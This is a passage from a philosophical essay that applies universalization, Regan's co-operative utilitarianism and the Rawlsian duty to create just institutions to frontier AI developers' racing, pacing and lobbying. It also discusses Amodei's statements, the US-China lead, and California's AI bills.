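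A developer's sincerity does not help much here. Karpf wrote that good intentions like Amodei's are "easily warped in utterly predictable ways", and pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race that Amodei wanted to slow. Anthropic could still be right to think itself the most careful developer, but this shows that somebody else should check whether it is.

The same weakness affects Amodei's assurance that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed AI could be built safely. If every developer gave this assurance and kept it, they would stop one by one as each became alarmed, and the last one still building would be the one that most underestimated the danger.

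### "What if everyone felt free to do that?"

*The logic of universalization guides moral judgment* (Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2020) studies the question "What if everyone *felt free* to do that?" rather than "What if everyone did that?" Taken literally, the latter would make it wrong to be a dentist, because a society consisting entirely of dentists would collapse. But everyone can feel free to be a dentist without causing harm, because few people want to be one. Whether a general permission is harmful depends on how many people want to use it and how many it takes to cause harm. A general permission to build dangerous AI matters little if one company wants to use it, but a great deal if ten do.

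Levine and colleagues tested whether people judge this way. They gave 608 people stories such as this one. Twenty holidaymakers fish in a lake, and a new hook that catches far more fish comes on the market. If fewer than three people use it, no harm follows, but if more than seven do, the fish will be gone by the end of the summer. John wants to use it. In one version, none of the other 19 is interested. In the other, they would all like to use it but hold back for the sake of the fish. Either way, John knows nobody else will use the hook, so he will do no damage. Of the participants, 76% found his using it acceptable when the others were not interested, but only 44% did when the others wanted to use it and held back.

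Because people might have inferred that the neighbours disapproved, a second experiment, with 250 people, specified that all the neighbours wanted the hook but kept to traditional fishing out of personal conviction. John's using one was acceptable to 93% of participants when any number of hooks would have been harmless, and to 51% when more than five would have destroyed the fishery.

A third experiment bears on Parfit's hotel owner. John now runs a tour boat and wants to use a new motor oil that will kill the fish if too many people use it. Losing the fish would not hurt his business, so he could will that everyone use the oil. Even so, 71% of participants approved of his using it when nobody else was interested, but only 42% did when everybody was. They were evidently counting the fishermen's losses as well as John's. This fits the interpretation in *Contractualist Moral Cognition*, a review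 of such research, that people who universalize are working out something like what everybody could agree to.

Many people don't think this way. The gaps in the experiments suggest that about a third of the participants were universalizing. In a later experiment, 55% accepted John's conduct regardless of how many others were interested, and 18% always rejected it.

John also differs from an AI developer in that he is the only person who would use the hook. A developer that entered the race in 2026 would be more like an angler who arrives when 19 hooks are already in the water and says that one more will make no difference. Levine and colleagues told participants that nobody else would act, and excluded those who did not believe it. Their experiments therefore show that many people reject the excuse "nobody else is doing it, so I do no harm", but they did not test the developers' excuse that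 everybody else is already doing it.

### The speed one would choose for everybody

In *How we cooperate … perhaps*, the economist John Roemer (2015) turns Kant's question into a method of calculation. Game theorists usually assume that each player takes the others' choices as fixed and picks its best response. Roemer instead has each player ask what it would most like all the players to do. If the players are alike, they will all give the same answer, which he calls a simple Kantian equilibrium.

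Suppose two equal laboratories each choose a speed, and each earns its own speed multiplied by 12 minus their combined speed. Speed brings gains, but those gains shrink as the combined speed rises, because accidents become more likely. If each takes the other's speed as fixed, both settle at 4, and each earns 4 × (12 − 8) = 16. A laboratory that reasons as Roemer suggests looks for the speed that would be best if both chose it. It maximizes s × (12 − 2s), where s is the shared speed. The result is a speed of 3, at which each earns 3 × (12 − 6) = 18. Because the best shared speed is above zero, the example supports pacing rather than stopping.

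Roemer insists that none of this requires altruism, only that the players see they are in the same situation and trust each other to reason in the same way. This makes his method attractive for companies but also limits it, because the public is not one of the players. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, where racing alone brought 12, both developers would most like both to pace. If racing alone brought 30, each would most like both to pace with a probability of only about 69%, because a chance of being the sole winner would then be worth some risk of a race. The method leads to restraint only if the payoffs include enough of the harm a disaster would do.

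Real laboratories are unequal, so there is usually no single speed that each would choose for all of them. Roemer (2018) instead uses a test of proportion, which is met when nobody would want everyone's effort multiplied by the same factor. In the example, if the leader goes at 4 and the follower at 2, they earn 24 and 12. If both sped up or slowed down by 10%, they would earn 23.76 and 11.88, so neither wants a proportional change. But speeds of 3 and 3 also pass the test, as do 5 and 1. The test determines how fast the laboratories should go in total, but not which of them should be ahead, which is probably what they would argue about most.

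As evidence that people reason this way, Roemer cites an experiment in which one player could give money to another, the experimenters multiplied it, and the second player decided how much to return. In 11 of 34 pairs, the first player gave everything, as his theory recommends. Nine of those 11 partners returned at least what the first player had given, but only three returned the full Kantian share. Generosity might explain some of this just as well. The players who gave everything also tended to be those who trusted other people, and the developers lack that trust. A laboratory that keeps to a speed of 3 when its rival goes at 4.5 earns 13.5, while the rival earns 20.25. In an ordinary race, the slower laboratory would have earned 16.

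### When the others do not comply

Philosophers call this difficulty the ideal world objection. Some rules would be excellent if everyone followed them, but are what Podgorski's *Wouldn't it be Nice?* calls "extremely poor guides to action" when some people do not. According to Rumbold's *The ideal worlds objection* (2024), the difficulty threatens Kant's test and several other leading moral theories. "Nobody should build dangerous AI" may be a rule of this kind, because a careful developer that followed it alone would leave the field to careless ones.

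The natural remedy is to make the rule conditional. Parfit discussed this in *On What Matters* (2011), using pacifism as his example. If we could all will that nobody ever use violence, Kant's test seems to forbid self-defence. But we could also will the more sensible principle that nobody use violence unless others attack first, and then only with restraint. A terrible principle passes too, though: never use violence unless others attack first, in which case kill as many people as possible. If everyone followed it, nobody would attack first, so nobody would act on the instruction to kill.

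The principle "hold back unless somebody races, and then race flat out" has the same flaw. If one developer out of five refuses to hold back, all five race. The principle looks harmless if all developers follow it from the start, because then nobody races. Parfit's solution was to ask what would happen if *any* number of people acted on a principle, not only if all of them did. This one does badly by that standard. Under a better principle, the other four would go no faster than they must and would keep offering terms to the fifth.

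Podgorski has since argued that theories which allow for partial compliance face a version of the same objection. *Solving the Ideal Worlds Problem* (2021) proposes to do without comparisons of how things could go differently. In *Universal Law*, Sarkar criticizes Parfit's reading of Kant as "unmistakably consequentialist". Parfit would probably not have objected, since he thought the repaired formula supports rule consequentialism, the view that we should follow the rules that would make things go best.

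Korsgaard's way of dealing with non-compliance suits the developers' situation better. She discusses Kant's notorious example of a murderer who comes to the door and asks where his victim is. Kant thought it wrong to lie even to him. Korsgaard replies that morality needs two levels. The higher level is an ideal of how people should live together, in which nobody deceives or coerces anyone and everyone has a say. Where others behave badly enough, trying to live up to this ideal would make a person "a tool of evil", so the ideal becomes a goal to work towards instead. The lower level forbids anyone, even in the worst circumstances, to do what others in the same circumstances could not also do.

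Her model is Kant's account of war. He did not expect a state to disarm while its enemies were armed, but he thought the aim of peace should govern how it fought. For example, he ruled out hostile acts that would make it impossible for the two sides to trust each other afterwards. By analogy, a developer may compete while its rivals do, but only in a way that keeps an agreement possible, and it must work towards one.

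The analogy makes the developer's decision to race look somewhat more justified than it is. The person who lies at the door deceives only the murderer, who has lost his claim to the truth by being deceitful himself, while a developer that races endangers a great many people who have done nothing to deserve it. Korsgaard also says that people can assent to what others do only if they know about it and have some power to stop it. Most of the public knows little about frontier AI development and has little power to stop it.

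### Competing while seeking rules for all

Her two levels suggest a better maxim: "I will compete only while I also seek rules that would bind us all." If every developer acted on this, they would all be asking for binding rules, and none would be telling lawmakers that such rules were unworkable. Lawmakers would then very likely pass some. That would end the unregulated race, so nobody could go on acting on the maxim.

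That is not a contradiction in conception, as a similar case shows. Some critics of Kant said that his test forbids giving to the poor, because if everyone gave, there would be no poor people left to give to. Korsgaard answers, and Parfit agrees, that ending poverty is the *point* of giving. Likewise, a developer that seeks binding rules has achieved its aim once they are in place.

The maxim of seeking mutual restraint also works fairly well when others ignore it. A developer that asks for rules while its rivals lobby against them still competes, so it does not concede the race. It spends some money and annoys some investors, but it makes the rules a little more likely. If every developer instead followed "better us than them", each new careful company would only add a competitor.

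A company can also call for rules dishonestly, expecting never to get them or quietly working to weaken them. Such appeals impress people only because some of them are sincere. If every company made them insincerely, lawmakers would learn to ignore them all, and David Sacks's response to Amodei and Altman suggests that some officials already do. Insincere appeals therefore fail Kant's test at the first and stricter stage, as the false promise does.

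Kant's looser duties do not specify how much a person must do, but universalization suggests that a developer should seek restraint enough that, if every other developer did as much, binding rules would probably follow. Anthropic's earlier efforts fell short of this standard. Amodei wrote in 2026 that safety advocates, his company included, had mostly asked for transparency laws, export controls on chips, and data on AI's effect on jobs. He admitted that these were not enough, but said "they have felt like all that was possible". Had every developer asked for the same, the race would have continued despite the transparency laws. What was possible also depended partly on what the developers were willing to ask for. Amodei's later proposals, which include legal limits on speed, come much closer to the standard.

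Even if all developers lobby hard for rules, the rules may come too late. If a law takes three years and the danger arrives in one, no developer could want everybody to compete at full speed in the meantime. The maxim therefore needs a limit on speed as well, and a developer that keeps to that limit before there is a law will again have to worry about rivals that do not.

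## Doing one's part in the best plan others will join

When a developer slows down before any law requires it, the good it does depends on which rivals slow down too. Act consequentialism, the view that the right act is the one with the best results, takes this into account by telling each person to respond to what others actually do. But a group can still do badly even when each member does the best thing possible given what the rest are doing.

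Regan (1980), in *Utilitarianism and Co-operation*, gives the example of two people, Whiff and Poof, who each have a button. If both push, the outcome is worth 10 units of good. If neither pushes, it is worth 6, and if only one does, it is worth 0. Neither can influence the other. Suppose neither pushes. If Whiff alone had pushed, the outcome would have fallen from 6 to 0, so he acted rightly by the act consequentialist's test, and so did Poof. Yet the outcome is 4 units worse than if both had pushed.

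In the two-lab payoff table, developers with their own interests to protect faced a similar trap, but Whiff and Poof want exactly the same thing. So two developers that cared only about humanity could both keep racing, each correctly believing that slowing down alone would make things worse.

Regan offers a case against trying to close the gap by giving each person a share of the credit for what the group achieves. A benefit worth 50 takes 60 people to produce, and 59 are already taking part. Jones can join them or do something worth 1 on his own. As the sixtieth member he would get credit for a sixtieth of 50, which is less than 1, so if he follows the rule about credit, he will act alone and the whole benefit will be lost.

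### Why it isn't enough to do the right act

Regan wanted a theory whose followers, however many there are, always produce the best results they can as a group, given how everyone else behaves. He proved that no theory can guarantee this if it only tells people which acts to do. The button example shows why. If Poof ignores the theory and doesn't push, Whiff gets the best available result by not pushing either, so the theory must require him not to push. It must likewise require Poof not to push when Whiff doesn't. So when neither pushes, both have done everything the theory requires, yet they produce 6 when they could have produced 10.

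So a better theory has to require something besides acts. Regan's answer, co-operative utilitarianism, is that each person ought to cooperate, with whoever else is cooperating, to produce the best possible consequences given what the non-cooperators do. He breaks this down into five steps:

1. Be willing to do one's part in the best joint plan.
2. Find out who else is available, which means people who are willing, understand the situation and can tell who else is willing.
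3. Find out how everybody else is behaving, or how they would respond to what the group does.
4. Work out the best plan for the group in the light of that.
5. Do one's part in it.

In practice the cooperators also have to check one another for mistakes, and in Regan's full version they repeat the middle steps until they find none.

If Whiff and Poof both follow the procedure, they both push their buttons. If Poof is selfish and won't push, Whiff has no partner, and the best plan for him by himself is not to push. He has still done everything the theory requires. Regan quotes Colin Strang's remark that when a lifeboat takes two people to launch, a lone volunteer can only stand and wait. Unlike a selfish person who also leaves his button alone, Whiff would have pushed with a willing partner.

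The second step makes communication important. Suppose both men are willing, but Poof wrongly thinks Whiff is selfish. Poof won't push, and if Whiff realises this, he won't either, so their good intentions achieve nothing. In Regan's example Whiff and Poof can't influence each other, but people who can talk could easily correct such a belief, and talking is itself an act with consequences. A developer that is willing to cooperate but doesn't say so is therefore failing to do its part.

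Insincere signals can do more harm than silence. If Poof promises to push but doesn't, and Whiff believes the promise, Whiff pushes alone and the result is 0. If Poof had said nothing, they would probably have ended up with 6.

Regan didn't think a formal agreement was necessary. Whiff and Poof can cooperate without one if each is confident enough in the other, and people who make an agreement still have to trust each other to keep it.

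### Two willing labs, one unwilling and one unknown

Suppose there are four labs. A and B are willing to join a slowdown, C is not, and nobody knows whether D is. The outcome is worth 30 to the world if all four race. It is worth 20 if only one lab slows down, because that lab loses influence and the danger hardly falls. It is worth 40 if two slow down, 70 if three do and 100 if all four do.

If B, C and D are racing, A's pacing would only lower the value to the world from 30 to 20, and B is in the same position. Act consequentialism therefore lets them both race for ever, but Regan's theory does not. Once A and B recognise each other as willing to cooperate, their best joint plan is to pace, which brings the world at least 40. They needn't wait to find out what D will do, because pacing together is better whether or not D joins them.

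But they should tell D what they are doing. D may be racing only because it assumes everyone else is, and if it joined, the outcome would rise from 40 to 70. They should also consider how C would respond to pressure. Perhaps nothing they say will persuade it, but a law might force it to pace. If joint lobbying by A, B and D raised the chance of such a law by 20 percentage points, the expected outcome would rise by a fifth of the difference between 70 and 100, or 6 units. The plan should then include lobbying unless its drawbacks outweigh that gain.

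The pair's decision is harder if two labs cannot achieve much without a third. Suppose pacing by A and B alone is worth only 25, because C pulls too far ahead. If p is the chance that D will join, pacing is worth 70p + 25(1 − p) on average, which is more than 30 when p is above one ninth, or about 11%. Above that threshold, the pair should start even if they think D will probably refuse. If D refuses, they should speed up again and leave the offer open.

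Under Regan's theory, the right choice depends on whether D is actually willing, not on the odds. Sobel's *Utilitarianism and Cooperation* (2010) notes that Regan considers only "fully objective" theories, under which a person's obligations don't depend on beliefs that may be mistaken. The 11% is a guide for labs that have to decide without knowing whether D is willing. Real labs have an advantage over Whiff and Poof, who get one chance to push. A and B can pace for a few months and see what D does, although this may set them back a good deal if AI is advancing very fast.

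### How much can democracies slow down?

Amodei's claim that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead China has the same structure. He treats the companies in democracies as possible partners and the projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party as the ones that will race on. If the partners slow by more than their lead, the Chinese projects could pull ahead. He warns, in a passage quoted in *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026), that these projects could then "militarily dominate democracies", even if they avoided losing control of their AI. In an earlier interview with ChinaTalk, he called it "absolutely correct" that China would jump ahead if the United States slowed itself down.

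The argument limits how much a country can slow down, but it also implies that a country with a lead has some room to slow. Many people who use the argument leave this out. Lawfare gives examples from the campaign for a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, whose supporters argued that state rules would give China the advantage. That concern could justify rejecting a rule that would use up the whole lead, but not one that would shorten it by a week or two.

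How long a lead lasts depends on how much the leader slows down. If American labs are six months ahead and drop to half their rivals' speed, they lose half a month of lead every month, so the lead lasts a year. At three quarters of their rivals' speed, it lasts two years.

This assumes that the rivals' speed stays the same, which it may not. A newsletter post, *America First*, suggests that foreign labs may depend heavily on what American models have already shown to be possible. If so, a slowdown among American labs alone would slow foreign labs too. If half of the rivals' progress came from following the Americans, American labs that dropped to half speed would slow their rivals to three quarters of full speed, and the six-month lead would last two years instead of one. The post describes this as speculation and proposes measuring how much of each foreign release derives from American models.

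It is also unclear what the lead consists of. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) argues that a research lead of a few months matters much less than America's advantage in computing power, which he puts at about nine to one. He estimates that a leading American lab has about 3.5 times the computing power of its Chinese counterpart and could do research about 1.9 times as fast if their models were equally capable. On those figures, the American lab could slow to a little over half its full speed and still match the Chinese lab.

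Parrack would limit the computing power spent on research while letting companies keep deploying AI. Suppose America has nine units of computing power and China has one, and China spends half of its unit on research. If America spent the same amount on research, it would have 8.5 units left for other uses against China's 0.5, or 17 times as much. America could then run far more AI workers and cyber defenders than China, even if its models were no better.

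These figures suggest there is room for a substantial slowdown, but they depend on assumptions that could prove wrong. China might pool its computing power in one project while American companies stayed divided, or export controls on chips might break down. Spies might also steal the best American models, which would immediately erase much of the lead no matter how fast the companies were moving. Parrack sees the risk of theft as a reason to slow down, since the labs could use the time to improve their security.

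Anthropic likewise counts computing power as the democracies' main advantage, and wrote in May that their task was largely to avoid squandering it. By the autumn, Amodei was willing to give up some of that advantage. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) quotes him as writing that going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" "gives up relatively little strategic advantage". He compared such a limit with Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each side able to deter the other. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei added in November that America's advantage was large enough to allow reasonable precautions.

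Regan's third step also involves working out how the Chinese projects would respond to a slowdown or a sprint. Bauschard agrees that America can't simply stop, but he complains that Amodei doesn't say which capabilities count as a lead or how a better model would produce military domination. He also cites a warning that if Beijing thought American companies were close to a decisive advantage, it might move against Taiwan or try to disrupt their work before they gained it. If so, a bigger lead could make the world more dangerous.

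It is also not obvious that China is like C, the lab that will not join. Amodei himself welcomed the White House's agreement with China on a hotline for reporting AI incidents. A hotline is much less than a joint slowdown, but it makes China look a little more like D, to whom the willing pair owed an offer.

### Other ways to close the gap

Rule consequentialism would give Whiff and Poof a rule to follow. Brad Hooker, its best-known recent defender, judges a code of rules by its results when 90% of each new generation accepts it. The simple rule "Push" faces the ideal world objection, because if Poof ignores it, Whiff pushes alone and the result is 0. Regan complains that such theories excuse people from the "messy business" of finding out who their partners are. Hooker's code does include a rule to prevent disasters, which would sometimes allow a developer to act differently from the others.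 A code could also contain the rule "Pace if enough others will, and keep trying to recruit them." That rule would be very close to Regan's advice, and Regan concedes that the rival theories tend to agree in practice.

In the 1980s, Derek Parfit raised a different objection to some moral theories. He called a theory directly collectively self-defeating if, by all successfully following it, people achieve the aims it gives each of them less well than if nobody had followed it. His example was the common belief that parents should give priority to their own children. Suppose two parents can each save either their own child from some harm or the other's child from a greater one. If each puts their own child first, both children suffer the greater harm. He concluded that the belief needs revising for such cases.

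A chief executive who says he must put his own shareholders or his own country first is in much the same position as the parents. In the prisoner's dilemma, if every company is loyal to its shareholders, all the shareholders end up worse off. Act consequentialism escapes Parfit's charge because it gives everyone the same aim. Whiff and Poof would also be following act consequentialism if they both pushed. Its fault is only that it allows the worse outcome as well as the better one.

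In *What If I Cannot Make a Difference (and Know It)* (2015), Felix Pinkert keeps act consequentialism but adds a requirement. People must do what is best given how others act, and it must also be true that they would have done what was best if others had acted differently. This is a good test of the excuse that a company can't slow down alone. The excuse holds only if the company would slow down with others, so a company that would race regardless fails the test even while its rivals are racing. But this requirement alone would allow two labs to wait for each other indefinitely, each ready to follow. To avoid this, they need Regan's second step, or at least one of them has to speak first.

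Christopher Woodard goes further than Regan by arguing, in *Reasons, Patterns, and Cooperation* (2008), that a person can have a reason to play their part in a good pattern of action even when the others won't play theirs. He applies this to Bernard Williams's story of Jim, a traveller who can save nineteen captives by shooting a twentieth. If Jim refuses, a soldier will shoot all twenty. In the best pattern, neither Jim nor the soldier shoots anyone. Woodard thinks this gives Jim some reason not to shoot, even though the soldier does not intend to cooperate.

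On this view, a developer has a reason not to build dangerous AI even if all its rivals are building it, though other reasons can outweigh this one. That reason would explain why "they would have built it anyway" sounds like an inadequate excuse even when it is true, and why a developer that races might owe more effort towards an agreement than one that doesn't.

### Finding partners and agreeing on a plan

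The obvious difficulty with Regan's theory is that willingness to cooperate is hard to see. After the July statement on pacing, the Center for American Progress, a think tank, pointed out that two of the companies voicing support for a coordinated slowdown had not begun any formal pause. This is weaker evidence that they are unwilling than it looks, because a willing lab that has no partners yet may race just as an unwilling one does. Similarly, a willing Whiff and a selfish one both leave their buttons alone.

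It is more useful to look at actions that come easily to a lab willing to join in mutual restraint and that an unwilling lab would rather avoid. Altman's promise to take in outside evaluators is one, and so is his statement, also reported by ABC News, that OpenAI need not wait for a law or an antitrust exemption to work on safety. Suppose a lab is as likely as not to be willing, and that 80% of willing labs but only 20% of unwilling ones would take in evaluators. A lab that takes them in is then 80% likely to be willing. By contrast, Karpf mentions that Anthropic was boasting of a potential $30 trillion market, which rivals may well read as a plan to keep racing.

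Regan also worries about a person who would stop being willing to cooperate as soon as others believed he was willing. A lab might sincerely favour a slowdown while everyone was racing, then be unable to resist overtaking the others once they had slowed. Regan suggests, a little reluctantly, that the group could exclude such a person. A penalty for breaking the agreement might be enough to keep such a lab in the group.

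Regan allows that it may be enough for people to formulate the required propositions about one another and act on them. He does not require warm feelings or deep conviction. For a company, which may not have attitudes in the ordinary sense, willingness could be a standing policy to slow down on stated terms if named rivals do so too, with somebody responsible for checking whether they have. This is a reply to readers who object that morality should govern only a company's conduct, not its attitudes.

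Checking takes time, and developers' models keep improving while they investigate each other. Regan admits that his procedure can sometimes do more harm than good. In his most fanciful example, a mad telepath will blow up Macy's if he detects Whiff using the procedure. Regan therefore recommends a simplified version for everyday use, in which people make a reasonable judgement about who is willing to cooperate and then act on it.

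Disagreement about the plan is a more serious problem. Regan assumes that cooperators know the results of each joint plan, and he counts a well-meaning person who is mistaken about them as unavailable for cooperation. By that standard, two labs that disagree about how dangerous AI is might each treat the other as unavailable, and the slowdown would split into groups too small to achieve anything. Labs should be more forgiving and look for a plan that enough of them can accept for different reasons. If A and B favour strict limits on training, but D would accept only outside evaluators and tests before release, the weaker plan may do more good with three labs than the stricter one with two.

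Each lab may also favour the plan that keeps it ahead. In *Doing Our "Best"?*, Hayward (2023) says he wants the world to become a better place and that it would be "terribly self-important" to care whether he was the one who made it so. A developer that agreed with him would accept a good plan written by a rival, even one that let the rival keep its lead.

A developer might still reasonably ask whether the plan was fair. Like Roemer's test of proportion, Regan's theory does not settle who should be ahead. It ranks plans by their total results, so it could require D to give up most of its business while A and B gave up almost nothing, if the total was even one unit better than under a plan of equal sacrifice. D might refuse such a plan without being selfish.

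## The duty to help create just rules, applied to lobbying

The labs are badly placed to decide among themselves what plan would be fair. Each would be a judge in its own case, and the public, which bears most of the risk, would have no say. John Rawls and Immanuel Kant both held that public institutions should settle such disputes, and that people who lack these institutions have a duty to help create them.

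Rawls calls this the natural duty of justice in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). For him, a natural duty is one that people have whether or not they have agreed to anything, like the duty not to be cruel. In section 19, he says that people must support and comply with just institutions that exist and apply to them, and must also "further just arrangements not yet established", at least when they can do so "without too much cost to ourselves". In section 51, where he argues for the duty, he requires somewhat less, since people need to help only when they can do so "with little cost to ourselves". A company that had to spend a tenth of its profits on the effort might have a duty to do so under the first wording but not the second.

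Rawls asks what principles people would choose for their society if they did not know their own place in it. He thinks they would not make the duty to support just institutions depend on whether each person had consented to them or accepted their benefits, because people would then trust one another less and the state would rely more on force. The duty therefore supplies some of the trust that players in an assurance game lack.

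Kant's reason has more to do with authority than with trust. In the *Doctrine of Right* (1797), he argues that people who cannot avoid living side by side must leave the state of nature, a condition without common laws or judges, even if they are all kind and well-meaning. Until they do, each acts on his own view of what is right, and nobody's view has authority over anybody else's. People who fight in this condition do each other no injustice, Kant writes, but they do wrong "in the highest degree" by wanting to remain in it.

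Suppose a developer carefully estimates that a new model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a catastrophe, and decides that the benefits justify releasing it. Even if the estimate were correct, Kant would object that the developer had decided this for everyone else. He would therefore reject self-regulation even if every company kept its commitments. Amodei has the more practical worry that a single company's defection could put the public at risk, which is why he wrote that "no one should trust self-regulation" as a complete solution (quoted in Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*).

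### The argument to a developer

Applied to a frontier developer, the argument goes like this:

1. By racing, the developer imposes a serious risk on people who have not consented to it.
2. Only public rules can govern that risk fairly.
3. The developer can help to create such rules at a bearable cost.
4. Anyone who imposes such a risk, and can help to create fair rules for it at a bearable cost, must do so.
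5. So the developer must help to create them.

Developers that call the race dangerous can hardly deny that they impose a risk. Drivers and airlines also endanger people who never agreed to it, but they must follow rules on licensing, inspection and insurance, made by legislators whom the people at risk can vote for. Even an American AI law would give only some of the people at risk that vote, since an AI takeover would also harm Brazilians and Kenyans, who can't vote in elections for Congress.

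It is harder to show that only public rules will do, because fear of lawsuits also makes companies careful. But a company can pay no more than it owns, so this fear gives it little extra reason to avoid a disaster that would bankrupt it many times over. Liability is also a public rule, and it can be combined with the others. Amodei wants both regulation and liability, and in a passage that Mowshowitz quotes with approval, he says that complying with AI legislation should not protect a company from being sued.

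Public rules can be unfair, and Rawls asks people to further only *just* arrangements. A developer could use this as an excuse not to support a bill, because almost every bill has some defect. The developer should ask whether the bill would be fairer than no rule, rather than whether it is the bill they would have written.

Whether the cost is bearable depends on what counts as a cost. A developer cannot count all the profit it would lose under a fair rule, just as a factory owner who dumps waste in a river cannot object that a ban would take away the money he saves by dumping, because he had no right to save it that way. The developer can count what it spends on the campaign, and perhaps its losses to competitors the rule does not reach. Rawls also wrote his cost clause for people in general, including bystanders. A company that helps to create a danger owes more than one that merely knows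 of it, as someone who pushed a child into a pond must bear more to rescue the child than a passerby must.

Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, a group that campaigns for AI regulation. That is 0.002% of the company's trillion-dollar valuation. Even fifty times as much would be only 0.1%, which is surely "little cost" under either of Rawls's wordings. The political damage is harder to measure. Amodei says that parts of the government have been hostile to Anthropic partly because it was willing to fight for regulation.

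A. John Simmons, a philosopher who doubts that most people have a duty to obey their state, questioned Rawls's theory in *Moral Principles and Political Obligations* (1979). He imagined an institute that does good work for philosophers and asks each of them to pay dues. Simmons argued that he would not owe the institute money even if it were just and its rules mentioned him. His example mainly concerns obedience to existing institutions, but a similar problem arises for the duty to help create new ones. Many just institutions do not yet exist, and a general duty to further justice does not explain why an AI company should work for AI laws rather than, say, fairer drug patents.

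The explanation must be that the company helps to create this danger. Its duty therefore rests partly on the ordinary duty not to endanger others. This strengthens the argument, because even people who reject natural duties of justice usually accept that one. Simmons also follows John Locke in thinking that people can respect each other's rights without a common authority. Perhaps a hermit can, but a frontier developer cannot avoid exposing other people to the risks it creates.

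### Duties of companies

Rawls wrote about what individuals owe. Christian List and Philip Pettit argue in *Group Agency* (2011) that an organisation can also be responsible for its actions if it faces a morally significant choice, can form a judgement about that choice and controls what it does. A company that publishes safety policies and decides when to release its models seems to qualify. Anyone who doubts this can assign the duty to the executives who make those decisions.

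Milton Friedman complained in 1970 that executives who pursue social causes are spending other people's money. His objection applies less to Anthropic and OpenAI, which are public benefit corporations, whose directors may legally weigh a public purpose against profit. Nien-hê Hsieh offers a reply that also covers Meta and Google. His *Does Global Business Have a Responsibility to Promote Just Institutions?* (2009) argues that multinational companies must help promote decent institutions in countries that lack them, because of their duty not to cause harm.

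Joseph Heath reaches a similar conclusion from premises that Friedman might have liked. In *Morality, Competition, and the Firm* (2014), he argues that society lets firms pursue profit because competition usually makes people better off. When the market fails, as when a factory pollutes a river at no cost to itself, that justification disappears. Heath concludes that firms should not exploit such failures, even where the law allows it, or oppose regulation that aims to correct them. The risks of frontier AI fit this description closely, because most of the losses would fall on people who are neither buyers nor sellers.

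Under Heath's theory, a developer may not lobby to keep a gap in the law from which it profits, but it isn't clearly required to campaign for a law to close the gap. A duty to campaign would have to rest on the second half of Rawls's duty or on Hsieh's argument.

### Changing the law while driving for fun

Philosophers who write about climate change have argued over whether people should give up polluting or campaign for laws against it. In *It's Not My Fault* (2005), Walter Sinnott-Armstrong considers a drive taken for pleasure in a car that burns a lot of petrol. He tests a series of moral principles and finds none that condemns the drive, mainly because a single drive makes no difference to the climate. Governments can make a difference, so he thinks people should press them to act. He concludes that it is better to enjoy the drive while "working to change the law so as to make it illegal".

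Amodei and Altman take nearly the same position, with a training run in place of the drive. But there are hundreds of millions of drivers and only a handful of frontier developers, so a developer cannot claim that its actions make no difference. The claim is doubtful even for drivers, since John Nolt estimated in 2011 that the average American's lifetime emissions cause the serious suffering or death of one or two people. A developer is more like a large coal company than a driver, and few people would excuse a coal company for opening new mines because it also supported a carbon tax.

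In *Climate Change and the Moral Agent* (2013), Elizabeth Cripps distinguishes promotional duties to bring about collective action, mimicking duties to do what a fair collective scheme would require, and direct duties to reduce the harm from climate change or help its victims. She gives priority to promotional duties because only collective action can solve the problem, but the other duties still apply. This order seems right for an AI developer. An hour spent getting a law passed may do more good than an hour spent on the developer's own precautions, but one that has lobbied hard still has to ask what the law would require of it and how much of that it could do already.

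### What good faith requires

A company that lobbies in good faith supports at least some rules that require it to give something up. It gives up nothing by supporting rules that require only what it already does, or rules with penalties too small to change anyone's behavior. A company can give something up and still keep its place in the market. For example, a limit on the pace of AI development that slows every developer equally may leave the leader ahead but cost it a great deal of revenue.

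A developer must also not weaken in private the rules it supports in public. If it thinks a bill is badly drafted, it can propose changes in an open letter that others can answer. It acts in bad faith if it praises the bill and leaves a trade association to gut it. It should disclose the drafts it circulates and the money it spends, because the public cannot judge advice to lawmakers that it does not know about.

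Finally, a company has to accept that elected representatives decide. If it supports only a law it has written itself, it is still judging its own case, which Kant's duty was meant to end. It may argue against a stricter law, but it should obey the law once it passes and not spend the next session trying to get it overridden.

A company may still compromise by backing a weak bill when a strong one has no chance, provided that it admits the bill is weak and the bill leaves room for a stronger one later.

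### The fear of regulatory capture

The usual objection is that companies should have as little to do with writing their own rules as possible. George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries generally obtain regulation and shape it for their own benefit. One way is through fixed costs. Compliance that costs $20 million a year takes 0.1% of revenue at a company with $20 billion in revenue and 20% at one with $100 million, so the large company may welcome a rule that drives the small one out of the market.

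A law can avoid this by exempting small companies. California's SB 53, which became law in 2025, places its heaviest duties on frontier developers with annual revenues above $500 million. Amodei says he read up on the economics of regulatory capture in 2024 and concluded that it happens in some industries, but that the critics' use of the idea against AI regulation makes little sense. The critics have not been persuaded. 凤凰网's *网友炸锅，Anthropic CEO承认“幕后推动”AI法案* (2026), a Chinese report on the reaction to one of his posts, quotes a user who accused him of seeking control over who can develop AI. Other users thought he wanted to suppress open models, which anyone can download and run and which undercut Anthropic's prices.

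Even if that were his motive, it would not make a rule bad, because a rule has to be judged by what it does. A company that persuades lawmakers not to regulate it has captured them as much as one that writes their bill. Capture can also make a law too lenient. For example, a developer could write a law that lets it choose its own inspectors, which would harm the public without driving out any competitors. Lawmakers therefore have good reason to take drafts from many people besides the developers.

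### SB 1047, SB 53 and the money

California's SB 1047, which State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in 2024, would have covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write safety plans, be able to shut a model down, undergo yearly outside audits and report safety incidents within 72 hours. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, and OpenAI argued that the federal government should regulate such models instead. Musk supported it. Anthropic asked for amendments, including one to stop the state from punishing developers before any harm had occurred. After Wiener accepted many of the amendments, Anthropic told the governor that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks, but the governor vetoed it.

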